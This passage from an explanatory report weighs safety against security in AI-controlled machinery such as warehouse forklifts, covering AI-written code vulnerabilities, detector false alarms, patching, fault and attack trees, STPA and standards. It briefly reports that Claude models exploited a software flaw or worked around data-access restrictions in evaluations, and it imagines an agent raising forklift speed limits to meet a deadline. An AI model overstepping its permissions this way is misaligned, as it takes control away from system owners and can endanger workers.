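Wu and colleagues chose places where the original developers had made a security mistake, and for most of the tasks they favoured difficult cases, so their result does not show that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. The original code would have scored zero on these tasks. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a less extreme result from an older benchmark of web applications, where attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked.

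Existing code is one source of these mistakes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave five models 20 gaps to fill in real C and C++ projects. Each gap came in two versions, one with secure examples of similar code elsewhere in the project and one with insecure examples. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure examples. For GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code, so the problem was often not a lack of knowledge. In web applications that did not depend on the neighbouring code, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of secure results by only 3.4 points compared with having none. A manufacturer that adds AI-written functions to an old control program is closer to the C and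 C++ case.

Figures from software in use are lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 AI-generated files on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python files. This figure isn't comparable with the benchmark scores, because many ordinary files do nothing that affects security. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a project that traces publicly recorded vulnerabilities to AI-written code, found 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, after scanning 46,831 security advisories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could reflect more AI-written code, better detection or both. The total is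 probably too low, because much AI-written code carries no sign that AI wrote it.

The evidence that coding agents introduce vulnerabilities is therefore strong, but the evidence of how often they do so in everyday work is much weaker. None of these figures is specific to machines, vehicles or medical devices, where a flaw could injure someone.

Agents that act on other systems can breach security without writing any of a product's code. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions on access to data.

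### Unauthorised access without an attacker

On one view, an AI agent that gets into a system by mistake has caused a security failure, because security means protection against unauthorised access, whatever the motive. The EU's Cybersecurity Act likewise defines a cyber threat without requiring an attacker. The owner of the data loses control of it whether the access was deliberate or accidental, and a barrier that a malfunctioning agent got past would probably not have stopped a thief. Anthropic uses the term "cybersecurity incidents" for earlier, more serious cases involving its models.

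The other view is that this is not a security failure, because security is about malicious acts and nobody here meant any harm. On this view, the agent has malfunctioned and should be trained better or given fewer permissions. Calling the event a security failure could send investigators looking for an intruder who does not exist. It would also mean that a clerk who opens the wrong folder has caused a security incident.

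Asking whose system failed makes the two answers easier to reconcile. Suppose an agent that plans routes for the warehouse discovers that it can change the forklifts' speed limit, and raises it to finish a shift on time. The agent's developer has a malfunction to correct, but the forklifts' manufacturer has a security failure, because the forklifts accepted a command from a source that had no authority to give it. Fixing only the agent would leave them open to other unauthorised commands, including an attacker's.

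Such an agent also differs from ordinary accidental causes, such as dust, because it may try several routes past an obstacle until one works. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on an unprotected setting being hard to find by chance, and should design access controls as if someone were looking for it.

### An intrusion detector with too many false alerts

Some organisations use AI to detect attacks. An intrusion detector scores each network event, such as a login or a file transfer, by how suspicious it looks, and raises an alert when the score is high enough. Its mistakes can weaken security even if no attacker has tampered with it.

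Take a network with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events.

| | Events a day | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless events | 999,990 | 9,999.9 |

The probability that an alert is genuine is

9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The detector is right about 99% of events, but harmless events are so much more common than attacks that nearly all its alerts are false.

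If each alert takes five minutes to examine, the day's 10,010 alerts require about 834 hours, or more than 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A team of five can examine 480, less than 5% of the total. If they choose alerts at random, they will find a real attack about once every two days, although the detector flags nearly ten a day. Each analyst will see a genuine alert roughly once in ten working days. It is hard to stay attentive when dismissing every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time.

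Catching all ten attacks would hardly help, because the team would examine only 0.1 more true alerts a day on average. A stricter setting might catch only 80% of attacks but wrongly flag just 0.01% of harmless events. It would then produce eight true alerts and about 100 false ones a day, which the team could examine in nine hours of combined work. This setting detects fewer attacks, but the five analysts could find about eight a day instead of one every two days.

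Automatic responses would remove the wait for an analyst, but they would act on false alerts too. If the detector disconnected a forklift from the network at every alert, it would do so needlessly about 10,000 times a day. If it started a diagnostic procedure instead, each false alert could open a connection that an attacker might use. Podder and colleagues likewise warn that false alarms may create new paths for attacks.

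The numbers in this calculation are invented, and real detectors and networks vary widely. The calculation treats every event separately, but in practice analysts can group identical alerts, suppress those from a known harmless source and start with the most important systems. An attack may also trigger several alerts, which gives the team more chances to notice it. If it triggers five and the team of five still chooses at random, the chance that they examine at least one of those alerts is about 22%.

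## When protecting one weakens the other

Safety and security conflict when a measure lowers one risk and raises the other in the same system. For example, a login on a forklift's controls keeps strangers from driving it, but it also delays a worker who has to back the forklift off a colleague's foot.

To apply this definition, an analyst has to separate the harm done by attacks from the harm done by the security measure itself. Safety covers harm from any cause, including attacks, so a login that prevents ten injuries by intruders and causes one through delay would otherwise look like a pure gain for safety. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents a method for choosing responses to attacks, with one term for the harm from a successful attack and another for the physical risk that the response creates. The login lowers the first and raises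 the second, so it counts as a conflict even if it is well worth having.

Many conflicts between safety and security come from a particular design, and a better design would remove them. A lever that lets anyone reverse the truck half a metre at creeping speed, without logging in, would free the trapped foot and be of little use to a thief. A conflict is real only if every available design that reduces one risk increases the other. A tight budget can make a conflict look real when a more expensive design would remove it.

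### Two doors

A building's exit door has to let people out in a fire and keep intruders out at all times. The two demands apply to opposite sides of the door, so a push bar can open it from the inside without a key while the outside stays locked. Doors with electric locks are harder, because the designer has to choose what happens when the power fails. If the door unlocks, an intruder can get in by cutting the power. A mechanical push bar avoids most of that problem, although someone inside can still let an accomplice in.

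A person who endangers an aircraft may be outside the cockpit or inside it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that resist force and gunfire. They also considered what would happen if the pilots collapsed. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes how the door works on the Airbus A320. A crew member outside can enter an emergency code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside reacts, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot who suspects a hijacker can refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for five minutes.

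On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, who had decided to kill himself, kept the cockpit door locked and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. The crash killed 150 people (Carrier Management, 2016). The door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed any attacker would come from the cabin.

The BEA considered three changes: fingerprint readers for the flight crew, a key that a pilot takes when leaving the cockpit, and a reinforced door further back, which would put the lavatory inside the secured area. It recommended none of them, because each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and it considered an attack from the cabin the greater danger. With the reader and the key, safety does conflict with security, because anything that lets a captain in against the will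 of the person inside also helps a hijacker who has overpowered the captain. Moving the door would give hijackers no new way in, but it would cost money and leave passengers with one less lavatory. Spending that money could therefore have removed the conflict when a captain leaves only to use the toilet.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recommended instead that two crew members always be in the cockpit. Its task force saw no need for further immediate action on the locks, according to FlightGlobal. The BEA saw potential benefits in the two-person rule but warned that an extra person in the cockpit could be a security risk. A second person had also failed to prevent earlier suspected suicides, such as the 1999 loss of an EgyptAir jet with 217 people on board, Reuters noted (in Fortune, 2016).

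### A security update that stopped hospitals and flights

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for detecting attacks on computers. Windows machines that received it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft put their number at 8.5 million. No attacker was involved, as the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) told its members that day. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that researchers found interruptions at at least 759 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services with measurable disruptions, 239 were patient-facing. These figures do not measure how many patients were harmed.

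The software was good at catching attackers and able to do this damage because it ran in the core of the operating system, where a program can observe almost everything and an error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike also sent such updates to all its customers at once, because rules for detecting new attacks are most useful when they arrive quickly. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

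Most of this conflict was avoidable. A trial on a few ordinary Windows computers would very probably have exposed the fault, and releasing the new rule to one customer in a hundred first would have contained it. No design removes the delay, however, and the other customers lack the new rule until the trial ends.

### Checks that take time

Passwords on control consoles can create a hazard if they lock operators out or slow them down in an emergency, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. Where passwords are unsuitable, the guide suggests isolating the consoles physically or on the network.

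*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay when an emergency vehicle asks a traffic light for green. Before granting the request, a roadside computer checks that it recognises the vehicle and that nobody has altered the computer's own software. The tests used a simulated vehicle and real security hardware. In 50 trials, the decision took 423 milliseconds on average, and 95% of decisions took no more than about 559 milliseconds.

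The roadside computer renewed the evidence about its own software only every two seconds, so the evidence could be two seconds old when a request arrived. Nikou and colleagues did not accept evidence older than the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction. The vehicle must then send its request from a distance of at least

d = v · (L + A),

where v is its speed, L the decision time and A the age of the evidence at the request. At 110 km/h, with L at 559 milliseconds, d is 17 metres if the evidence is new and 78 metres if it is two seconds old. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from a setting that the operator can change, and triggering the request further from the junction would also help. Real junctions need longer distances than these, because crossing traffic has to clear first.

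Checks on an AI model can take much longer. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that covers different parts of an image and compares the model's answers. For some images, it can prove that no sticker up to a certain size would change the result. Each decision takes between 36 and 666 runs of the model. If one run took five milliseconds, the forklift, moving at two metres a second, would travel 36 centimetres during 36 runs and 6.7 metres during 666. The extra runs are needed when the answers disagree, which a successful sticker tends to cause, so the check can be slowest during an attack.

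More computing power would shorten the wait. Looser deadlines are another option, because many controllers can occasionally miss one without losing control. In *REPOSE*, Banerjee and Hasan (2026) report that adding security operations to a control system of this kind at 80% utilisation carries an overhead of 0.06% with looser deadlines, compared with 29% under hard deadlines. A safety engineer would first have to show that the forklift's brake tolerates the missed deadlines.

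### Accuracy given up for robustness

The defence that Saxena and colleagues tested also makes the model worse at recognising unaltered signs. An undefended model recognised 99.2% of them, while the defended one, which they had trained to cope with the covers, recognised 93.7%. The defended model did better on signs with adversarial stickers, recognising 85.7% compared with 76.6% for the undefended one.

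A more common defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on manipulated inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained this way with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were less accurate on unmanipulated inputs, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four test settings. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the average loss was 8.5 points.

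The loss in performance depends on the method and the task. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) scored object detectors on a scale from 0 to 100. Adversarial training reduced one detector's score on everyday photographs from 78.7 to 64.1. They then redesigned the detector to limit how much a small change in the image can affect its classifications. On road scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the redesigned version scored 80.0 on unaltered images and the original 79.8. Under an attack that makes the detector miss objects, the redesigned version scored 76.3 and the original 32.7. On the everyday photographs, however, the redesign alone lowered the score to 65.1. Better training can also reduce the loss. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports a loss of under five points in tests on models that recognise places,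 compared with 13 to 14 points for plain adversarial training at the same level of robustness.

Where a loss remains, the manufacturer has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the forklift's ordinary model misses 1% of people, or 90% when someone is attacking it, and an adversarially trained version misses 3% and 30%. If p is the share of encounters that involve an attack, the trained version misses fewer people only when

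0.03(1 − p) + 0.30p < 0.01(1 − p) + 0.90p,

which means p must exceed about 3.2%. Hardly any warehouse faces an attack in one encounter out of thirty. With these invented numbers, adversarial training would injure more people than it protected, unless attackers chose moments when a miss was far more dangerous than usual. A second detector of another kind would be a better investment.

### Disclosure to reviewers and attackers

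To check whether a robot stops in time, an independent reviewer needs the settings of its safety filter, but an attacker using Bao and colleagues' method needs them too. Secrecy may be one reason most of Wang and colleagues' stickers failed on real cars. But an attacker can buy a robot and take it apart, while a reviewer may not have the time or permission to do so. Giving reviewers the details in confidence removes much of the conflict, though it excludes the outside researchers who find many of the flaws.

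### The patching dilemma

A security fix changes a product that engineers have already tested, and the change may make it dangerous. If they retest first, the vulnerability stays open in the meantime. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites British health service guidance that patching a medical device can take three months from the day the fix is available. Operators of industrial systems may have to schedule the shutdown weeks ahead, according to NIST, which wants both vendor and user to test updates thoroughly. They have reason to be careful. About 12% of security patches are defective, according to research cited in *SoK* (2025): 7% do not fully fix the vulnerability and 5% introduce a new one. (EU law adds its own duties on updates after sale.)

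Suppose a researcher finds a printed pattern that makes the forklift's model overlook anyone who wears it. The manufacturer retrains the model to recognise people despite the pattern, then tests both versions on 100,000 ordinary images of people. The new version misses 300 people whom the old one recognised. It also recognises 500 whom the old one missed, so the total number of misses falls from 1,000 to 800, and the fix seems to have improved safety as well, despite the new mistakes.

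These 300 are negative flips, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines as cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They make up 0.3% of the 99,000 people the old version detected. If most of them are kneeling at low shelves, trucks will start failing to detect workers in a position that was safe the day before. A warehouse may also have put up a barrier where it knew the old model was weak, but it will have none at the new weak spot.

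In conventional software, engineers can often work out which functions a changed line of code affects. Retraining, however, can change parameters throughout a model, so nobody can be sure which situations need retesting. Language models have the same problem, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict which correct answers will become wrong after an update.

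Whether a manufacturer should retest a security fix before releasing it depends on the likelihood of an attack, which is hard to estimate. Suppose retesting takes 30 days and the untested version has a 5% chance of a dangerous error that the retest would catch. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a day, the chance of at least one attack during the retest is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If an attack and an error would do equal harm, waiting is slightly safer. If instructions for printing the pattern then appear online and the daily chance rises to 1%, the chance of an attack during the retest rises to about 26%, and the manufacturer should release the fix at once.

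A temporary measure can make the choice less urgent. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) describes official US advice for systems that cannot be patched immediately. The advice includes dividing up the network and "virtual patching", which means blocking an attack before it reaches the vulnerable device. Neither would stop a pattern that the camera sees. Limiting the trucks to walking pace would help, but it would slow deliveries. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) presents a way to patch a device while it runs, giving control tasks priority over the patching. This can avoid the shutdown, but the manufacturer still has to retest.

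### Ways to settle a conflict

The simplest rule is to put human life first. NIST states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable". Taken literally, this would rule out the forklift's login, even if it stopped many intruders. The rule also doesn't settle cases where either choice puts lives at risk, as with the cockpit door or the untested patch. And attackers who know that safety takes priority can exploit it, for example by setting off a fire alarm to unlock the doors. Protesters used traffic cones in a similar way to stop driverless taxis.

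Separating the functions avoids many of these choices. If a laser scanner with its own connection to the brake also protects people, the manufacturer can patch the camera model quickly, because the scanner can still stop the truck if the new version misses someone. NIST recommends that operators consider physically separate network switches for safety systems. But separation adds cost and tends to erode. Some modern safety systems exchange data with the control system because operators want the information, and the Triton attackers reached their target over the plant's network. A scanner would also stop the truck for a harmless sheet of plastic, which the camera model could have learned to ignore.

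Manufacturers can also release an update in stages, starting with a few trucks and continuing only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that show up immediately, like CrowdStrike's, but poorly for rare ones. If a new model causes one dangerous miss in 10,000 days of truck operation, a three-day trial on 100 trucks has about a 3% chance of revealing it. During the trial, the rest of the fleet remains vulnerable, and an attacker who obtains the new version can compare it with the old one to find what the manufacturer fixed.

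Somebody still has to decide when to stop waiting, and many organisations would do better to name that person in advance than to let two departments argue during an emergency. But the person needs to understand both risks and may be hard to find. Safety practitioners surveyed in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) agreed that they and their security colleagues rarely interact when setting requirements or assessing systems. A single decision-maker can also be wrong, unavailable or, in the worst case, the threat, as in the Germanwings cockpit, where a switch gave the final decision to whoever was inside.

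## Assessing accidental and malicious causes together

A joint analysis is a single risk assessment that covers both accidental and malicious causes of harm. The first difficulty is calculating the risk. Safety engineers can combine the failure rates of independent parts, but attacks have no stable rate. An attacker can also disable duplicated parts together, or try another method when a defence works.

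### One shared weakness

Suppose the forklift has two detectors, a camera and a laser scanner, and accidental faults make each of them miss one person in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both detectors miss the same person only once in a million encounters, as with two cameras that get dirty independently. Now suppose both receive their software through the same update channel, and that in one encounter out of 10,000 an attacker has used a flaw in that channel to disable both. The probability that neither detects the person becomes

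0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101,

which is about 100 times as high. Making each detector ten times as reliable would now lower it by only about 1%, while fixing the flaw would lower it by 99%.

The calculation assumes that the attack always disables both detectors and that both figures are probabilities per encounter between a truck and a person. An analyst cannot add a probability per year to a probability per encounter. The most important assumption is that accidental failures are independent, because the same dust, power supply or careless technician may affect both detectors. If 5% of each detector's failures hit both at once, accidents alone blind the truck in about 51 encounters per million, and the attack makes the total about 3 times as high instead of 100 times.

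Standard-setters are also wary of very low failure probabilities. For safety functions that seldom have to act, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, allows no target below one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands for a single safety system, even one with several channels. According to IEC, the new edition's part on hardware also adds requirements on failures with a common cause.

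The attack figure is much harder to justify than the other two. A manufacturer can check a miss rate of one in 1,000 by sending test dummies in front of the truck 100,000 times. No such test exists for the chance of an attack, which can rise overnight if someone publishes instructions. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) calls calculating probabilities "debatable" for one version of fault trees adapted to security. That version's developers preferred to ask how a system fails.

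Safety engineers already deal with causes that have no known rate. According to the IEC draft, the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or programming, cannot in general be quantified. The draft instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling such mistakes, and a manufacturer who meets them all may treat the target as achieved. A vulnerability or a blind spot in the camera model resembles a programming mistake in that every unit has it and it has no effect until a particular input triggers it. It therefore seems sensible to choose defences mainly by how bad the harm would be, and to use attack probabilities to test how much a decision depends on them. In the example with independent detectors, any attack probability above one in a million at least doubles the total, so the manufacturer can decide to fix the flaw without knowing the exact probability.

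### Trees that combine faults and attacks

The most common joint methods extend the fault tree, in which an analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down to its causes. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. A small combined tree for the forklift might look like this:

- The truck does not brake for a person if
  - the brake is worn out, or
  - both detectors miss the person, which happens if
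    - the lens is dirty and the scanner has a fault, or
    - an attacker reaches the update channel and the truck accepts a forged file.

A program can list the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough for the unwanted event. Here they are a worn brake, a dirty lens together with a scanner fault, and access to the update channel together with an accepted forgery. The last includes no detector fault, so the second detector gives no protection against this attack. A fuller tree would also include combinations of accidental and malicious causes, such as an attacker disabling the scanner and waiting for the lens to get dirty.

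Probabilities are harder to combine because fault trees and attack trees treat alternatives differently, as Kolb and colleagues explain. Suppose an attacker has two routes to the controller, with success rates of 30% and 20%. The usual fault-tree formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 44%, because either event may happen by itself. The usual attack-tree formula gives 30%, because the attacker picks the better route. The right formula depends on whether an attacker who fails on one route can still try the other, and neither tree contains that information.

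Trees are good at showing how known causes combine but poor at revealing causes that nobody has thought of. A worker crouching behind a pallet, for example, will appear in the tree only if an analyst includes him. When Kolb and colleagues surveyed the literature up to 2020, they found no large case study of any joint method, although many existed for safety and for security separately. The largest tree in their comparison had 24 gates, the points where causes combine. Some newer work uses more realistic settings, such as the smart-grid and aerospace case studies in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025).

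Drawing large trees by hand takes too long and leads to mistakes. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents SAFT-GT, a set of programs that automates much of the work. A safety engineer still draws the fault tree and marks the places where an attack could cause a fault. The programs then record which software components exchange data, list the installed packages, look up their known vulnerabilities in a public database, and attach matching attack trees at the marked places. A model checker (a program that analyses such models mathematically) then calculates the mean time until the unwanted event.

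To get a rate for each attack, SAFT-GT uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known vulnerability. If s is the probability of exploitation within 30 days, the daily rate is

λ = −ln(1 − s) / 30.

A score of 5% gives a mean time to exploitation of about 585 days. But the score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, not on a particular machine, and the calculation assumes a constant rate, although the rate changes after a patch or a published attack. Pekaric and colleagues recommend using the results only to compare configurations of the same system.

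In a test on a drone whose control software had 21 components, SAFT-GT found 77 relevant vulnerabilities, and a hand-drawn tree for injury to a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. That growth is partly artificial, since a broad text search probably added vulnerabilities that did not apply. A full run took about 15 minutes, of which the model checker needed only a few seconds. The analysis can therefore be repeated after each software update, but it is too slow to help a drone that is already under attack.

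Pekaric and colleagues also presented the toolchain to seven researchers at a two-hour workshop. Six rated the whole approach as relevant or very relevant. One said it was applicable overall and six were neutral, but they answered this question before hearing how the trees are combined. Five were neutral on whether combining the trees is relevant in practice. The participants knew more about safety than about security, and none tried the tool. The study shows that a computer can build and analyse such trees quickly, but it does not show that engineers who use them prevent more accidents or attacks.

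SAFT-GT's reliance on public databases is a serious weakness for products with AI. For example, a printed pattern that hides a person from one manufacturer's camera model will have no entry in these databases. Experts at the workshop raised the general problem of unrecorded attacks. Engineers can add such attacks to SAFT-GT by hand, but only if they already know about them.

### Analysis of control and feedback

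Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to control the system so that it stays within safe limits, even if no part broke. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) applies the same idea to security. This version, known as STPA-Sec, focuses on the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable rather than on the attacker.

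On the forklift, the analysis goes as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured worker or a warehouse that cannot operate.
2. They name the hazards that lead to these losses, such as a truck moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance.
3. They draw who or what controls what, and where the feedback comes from. The controller commands the brake and receives images from the camera. The warehouse software sends the truck its route, a supervisor sets the speed limit, and the manufacturer supplies updates.
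4. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous. The brake command may be missing when a person is ahead, come too late, or end before the person has moved away. It may also come when it should not, for instance when a sudden stop would tip a high load.
5. They look for reasons why each of these could happen, including deliberate ones.

In the example of the missing brake command, the controller does not send the command because its information about the aisle is wrong. Dust, an altered image, a frozen video stream or a worker in an unusual posture can all cause this error. The analysts distinguish accidents from attacks only in the fifth step, so they cannot overlook a hazard because they disagree about which department is responsible for it.

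STPA covers two kinds of problem that are easy to miss in a fault tree of component failures. A model can work as designed and still fail to recognise someone. Problems can also be organisational, such as when a supervisor raises the speed limit before a holiday rush without knowing that the camera needs more time. But STPA does not give probabilities, so it does not show which of fifty scenarios the manufacturer should deal with first. The diagram is also abstract, so an arrow labelled "update" does not show whether the truck checks signatures.

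Later versions are meant to close that gap. STPA-SafeSec adds security constraints and links the abstract diagram to real components, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). Kolb and colleagues found that analysts still had to carry out the analysis by hand and needed expert knowledge of the system.

The developers of STPA have reported that it reveals the scenarios found with older safety techniques and many more. Comparisons that involve security are less one-sided. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) describes a comparison by Wei, who applied STPA-Sec and another method, CHASSIS, to autonomous vehicles. STPA-Sec was stronger on people and organisations, while CHASSIS has analysts follow the flow of information and consider what a misuser or attacker might do with it. An engineer concerned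 about the forklift's update channel would probably learn more from CHASSIS.

### A safety case with security claims

Trees and control diagrams help find dangers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the forklift, the main claim might be that a truck moving at up to two metres a second stops before it touches anyone in its lane. That claim depends on smaller ones: that a detector registers the person in time, that the controller passes on the command, and that the brake holds.

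Reviewers then look for doubts that would defeat a claim. If someone could replace the camera model, the miss rate measured in tests may no longer apply. The manufacturer has to answer with a security claim, for instance that the truck installs only files the manufacturer has signed. The evidence might include records of who can use the signing key and the results of attempts to install a forged file. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed this approach, which they call "security-informed safety". Zhao reports that Britain's National Protective Security Authority also considers a safety case incomplete if it ignores security.

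With this method, each team can see the other's assumptions, and both can see where an argument depends too heavily on a part that nobody can fully check. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying less on the model and more on simpler parts whose behaviour engineers can explain, such as independent monitors. In the forklift example, the claim that the truck stops would then depend mostly on the scanner.

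However, a safety case relies on people to identify hazards, and a reviewer who doesn't think of the update channel won't ask about it. Security evidence also goes out of date quickly. If an attempt to install a forged file fails in January, researchers may still discover a flaw in June that the test didn't cover. A safety case with security claims therefore needs an owner who reopens it when new flaws are found.

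### How international standards divide the work

The third edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised acts during hazard analysis. It contains no further security requirements and refers to IEC 62443, which divides security duties among plant operators, system integrators and product suppliers. A technical report, IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on coordinating the two standards.

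For machinery, IEC TS 63074 connects security with safety by explaining which parts of IEC 62443 matter for control systems that protect people. IEC 62061, a standard for designing such control systems, leaves security measures to an earlier version of IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2021, scope). IEC published the second amendment to IEC 62061 on 20 March 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Publication status |
|---|---|---|
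| IEC 61508 | Safety functions that use electronics or software | Second edition from 2010; voting on Part 1 of the third closed on 13 November 2026 |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | A series, with parts published separately |
| IEC TS 63074 | Security threats to the safety functions of machines | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions | Published in January 2024 |
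| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, in several parts | Committee vote on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in the electronics of road vehicles | Second edition published in 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Dangerous limits of vehicle functions that have no fault | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Published in 2021 |

In mid-November 2026, IEC (2026) still listed the third edition of IEC 61508 as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. Until then, manufacturers work with the 2010 edition, which dates from a time when hardly anyone used trained models to interpret camera images in safety functions.

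AI has so far had guidance of its own. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the report numbered TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The forklift's braking model belongs to the first group, and a scanner that stops an AI-driven truck belongs to the second. The successor series also deals with how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, according to ISO/IEC, but only as "general considerations". ISO/IEC is devoting Part 3 to examples of application. (European standards written for the AI Act are a separate project.)

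The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 applies as usual to AI software that engineers can develop and check with existing safety methods. If the software needs additional methods, manufacturers also have to follow TS 22440. The standard does not cover software for which no adequate methods exist, although it can cover the hardware that runs it. A model trained on photographs would probably need at least the additional methods, so its manufacturer would depend on TS 22440, which is partly still a draft.

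Carmakers have to divide the causes of a car's failure to detect a pedestrian among three standards. A broken camera falls under ISO 26262, a working camera dazzled by low sun under ISO 21448, and a manipulated image under ISO/SAE 21434. Each standard has its own analysis. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between safety and cybersecurity staff, but it does not require a joint analysis.

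### One analysis or two

Engineers disagree about whether this division is sensible. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) argues for a single definition covering both fields and for new methods based on it. In her view, security specialists focus too narrowly on protecting information and keeping intruders out. If the aim is to prevent a loss, it makes little sense to analyse its accidental and malicious causes separately.

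*SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) puts this argument into practice with a hazard analysis that separates an error's immediate effect on a component from the error's cause. An image that reaches the forklift's controller half a second late is equally dangerous whether the network is overloaded or an intruder is delaying the data. Analysts can therefore work out the consequences once and examine the causes afterwards. A single analysis can also reveal conflicts while changes are still easy to make. Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach*, from an engineering handbook, warns that working on safety and security entirely separately is inefficient and leads to much rework.

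The main argument for two separate analyses is that safety and security require different expertise. Johnson and Kelly, whose framework Zhao describes, attribute much of the difficulty of joint assessment to differences in process, information, language and professional outlook. They would have each field do its own analysis and exchange specific information with the other at agreed points. Pekaric and colleagues want a combined result, but they still have safety experts draw the fault trees and generate the attack trees separately, because attack trees are much more technically detailed. Merging the analyses can also hide distinctions that analysts need. Kolb and colleagues point out that analysts cannot use a tree to study trade-offs between safety and security if it does not distinguish faults from attacks.

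Security analyses also need updating more often than safety analyses. A new vulnerability may require a new security analysis within a day, while the physics of a braking truck stays the same for years. If the manufacturer had to reopen the whole assessment after every security finding, it would either stop updating the assessment or stop reading it carefully.

No evaluation so far settles the dispute, because none has applied both arrangements to the same product and compared the dangers each missed. The Safety Graph study supports at least combining the models, since the path to the reactor rupture appeared only when attacks, faults and safety procedures were in the same model. But separate teams could have supplied the parts of that model. For most manufacturers, the best arrangement is probably for safety and security specialists to start from one list of losses and hazards and one drawing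 of the system, then do their own analyses and compare findings at fixed points. A small company whose safety engineer and security engineer share an office may not need separate analyses.

Fixed points of exchange are useful only if the teams share their assumptions as well as their results. If a forklift's safety engineer reports only a miss rate of one in a million, the security team has nothing to check. If the engineer adds that the figure holds only if the camera and scanner fail independently, a colleague who knows that both receive updates from the same server can object before the forklift goes on sale.

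## What the AI Act requires on robustness, cybersecurity and safety components

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, but it leaves manufacturers free to analyse accidents and attacks together or separately. The Act does not apply this requirement to other AI in products, so a manufacturer first has to find out whether its system is high-risk.

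### How a product's AI becomes high-risk

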